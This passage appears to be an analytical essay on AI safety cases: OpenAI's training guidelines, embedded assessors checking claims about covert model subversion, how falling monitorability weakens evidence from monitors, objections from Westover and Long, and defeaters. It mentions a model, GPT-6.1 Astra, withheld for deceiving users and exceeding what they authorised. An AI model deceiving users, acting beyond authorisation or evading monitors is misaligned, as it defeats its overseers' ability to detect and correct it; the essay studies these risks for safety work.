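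*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes guidelines that apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Several of the technical guidelines turn a premise into something the developer measures. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and let their strongest models attack the sandboxes to find gaps.

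OpenAI's proposed principles for training frontier AI safely rely mainly on people to challenge the safety case. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) that, under the principles, several of the developer's own senior managers should review the safety case, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should have the right to veto the run. The developer's managers responsible for the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

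The guidelines' nearest equivalents to defeaters are two headings that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). One is "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and asks for the most likely reason, much as BlackBerry QNX asked its engineers to argue that their system was unsafe. The other is "Residual risk completeness", where Mowshowitz worries about the habit of enumerating risks. None of the headings he lists is for stating assumptions. A dissent can reveal a hidden premise if somebody thinks of it, but without a list of premises, nobody knows which dissents to repeat for the next model.

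One premise that needs to be checked again for each new model is monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, is less monitorable than that of earlier models. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (People Matters, 2026) reports that OpenAI sees behaviour becoming harder to track as systems grow more capable. A safety case that relied on monitoring would therefore have weaker support if it were reused unchanged for a newer model.

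### Assessors inside the company

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards, which it describes as complementing its safety cases. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer:

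- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The fourth claim is a side-claim for the third. Suppose models attempted subversion five times. The chance that the monitors flagged nothing is 0.001% (0.1⁵) if they catch each attempt with 90% probability, but about 33% (0.8⁵) if they catch each with only 20% probability. A fall in monitorability therefore weakens the third claim even if the monitors still flag nothing, so the team should revisit both claims together.

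These assessors have access to material and people that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did not, including unreleased models, training data and researchers they can talk to. They can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

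### Two objections from November 2026

Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to pace AI development. Under such a scheme, a company has to halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe to deploy. He thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements of complicated documents, under strong pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

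Westover adds that the scheme would be wrong even if the company could identify every dangerous deployment. Thieves could steal a model, or the recipe for one, before the company deployed anything. A company that promises to stop later is also harder to believe than one that slows down now. He compares the scheme to a driver's plan to brake at the edge of a cliff. As a stopgap, he would prefer immediate legal limits, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

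In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, argues that the first two steps of safety engineering run into unsolved scientific problems when the system is a highly capable AI. Researchers study these problems under the name of agent foundations. The first step is to draw a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, the safety case leaves out some risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things beyond their control. The second step is to define the operating domain.

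The car in the earlier examples has an obvious boundary. An AI agent may write programs, run them on rented computers and start further agents, and it is unclear which of these belong to "the system". A safety case also needs an operating domain, which is at least as hard to define because people use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

Bloomfield and Rushby raise similar concerns in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which compares AI safety frameworks with the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight control. They worry that AI developers draw system boundaries too narrowly, and that the available methods lack theories for assuring a model's behaviour. They still recommend assurance cases, but they think the knowledge that goes into them is inadequate.

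There is still a reasonable case for writing safety cases, because doing so forces researchers to state their reasoning and may lead them to discover rare failures that a standard test would miss. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but thinks that fully implementing them would be far better than current practice. OpenAI has also shown that it will hold a model back, by cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised.

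That decision only partly answers Westover, who is concerned about a model that is dangerous when there is no strong evidence of the danger. The tests gave clear evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra, and Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

### Whether defeaters help

A defeater could record Westover's main objection: "unless nobody knows how to show that a model this capable is safe". Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the top claim would then be unsupported until someone refuted the defeater. An auditor who followed the rules would have a principled reason to refuse approval, which is more than Westover expects. But the company can mark the doubt as residual, and the top claim then counts as supported again. The pressure he describes would affect that decision. The safety case would record who made the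 decision and why, but this wouldn't ensure that the decision was a good one.

His point about theft is different, because a defeater has to attack a claim. If the top claim is only that deployment is safe, the theft of an undeployed model doesn't contradict it, and the safety case can be complete while the danger remains. The company would have to widen the top claim to cover everything it does with the model, including storage.

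The problems Long describes are easy to write as defeaters, for example "unless the system includes the agents that the model starts". Some have practical answers, such as forbidding the model to start other agents. For the rest, a defeater identifies a scientific question that must be answered before the argument can be completed. This helps researchers choose what to work on, but it doesn't give a company with a finished model a way to proceed.

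Assigning probabilities doesn't remove this difficulty either. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a scenario in which the evidence about scheming is quite favourable and the probability of scheming falls to around 3%. Its author gives evidence this favourable about a 15% chance. To bring the existential risk down to 0.25%, the developer would still need further evidence that is 13 times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. That would change the odds from 3:97 to 3:1,261, a probability of about 0.24%. The author finds it hard to see where such evidence would come from.

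Barrett and colleagues met the same difficulty in their shutdown plan. The developer can't rule out novel attacks in advance, so it monitors for them. This leaves a residual doubt, since some attacks may go unnoticed for too long. The team should weigh that risk before accepting it, but because the attacks are novel, nobody can say what they would look like or how much damage they would do in a day. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which would mean arguing that society could absorb an attack nobody foresaw. That argument would be mostly about hospitals, banks and power grids, which the developer doesn't control.
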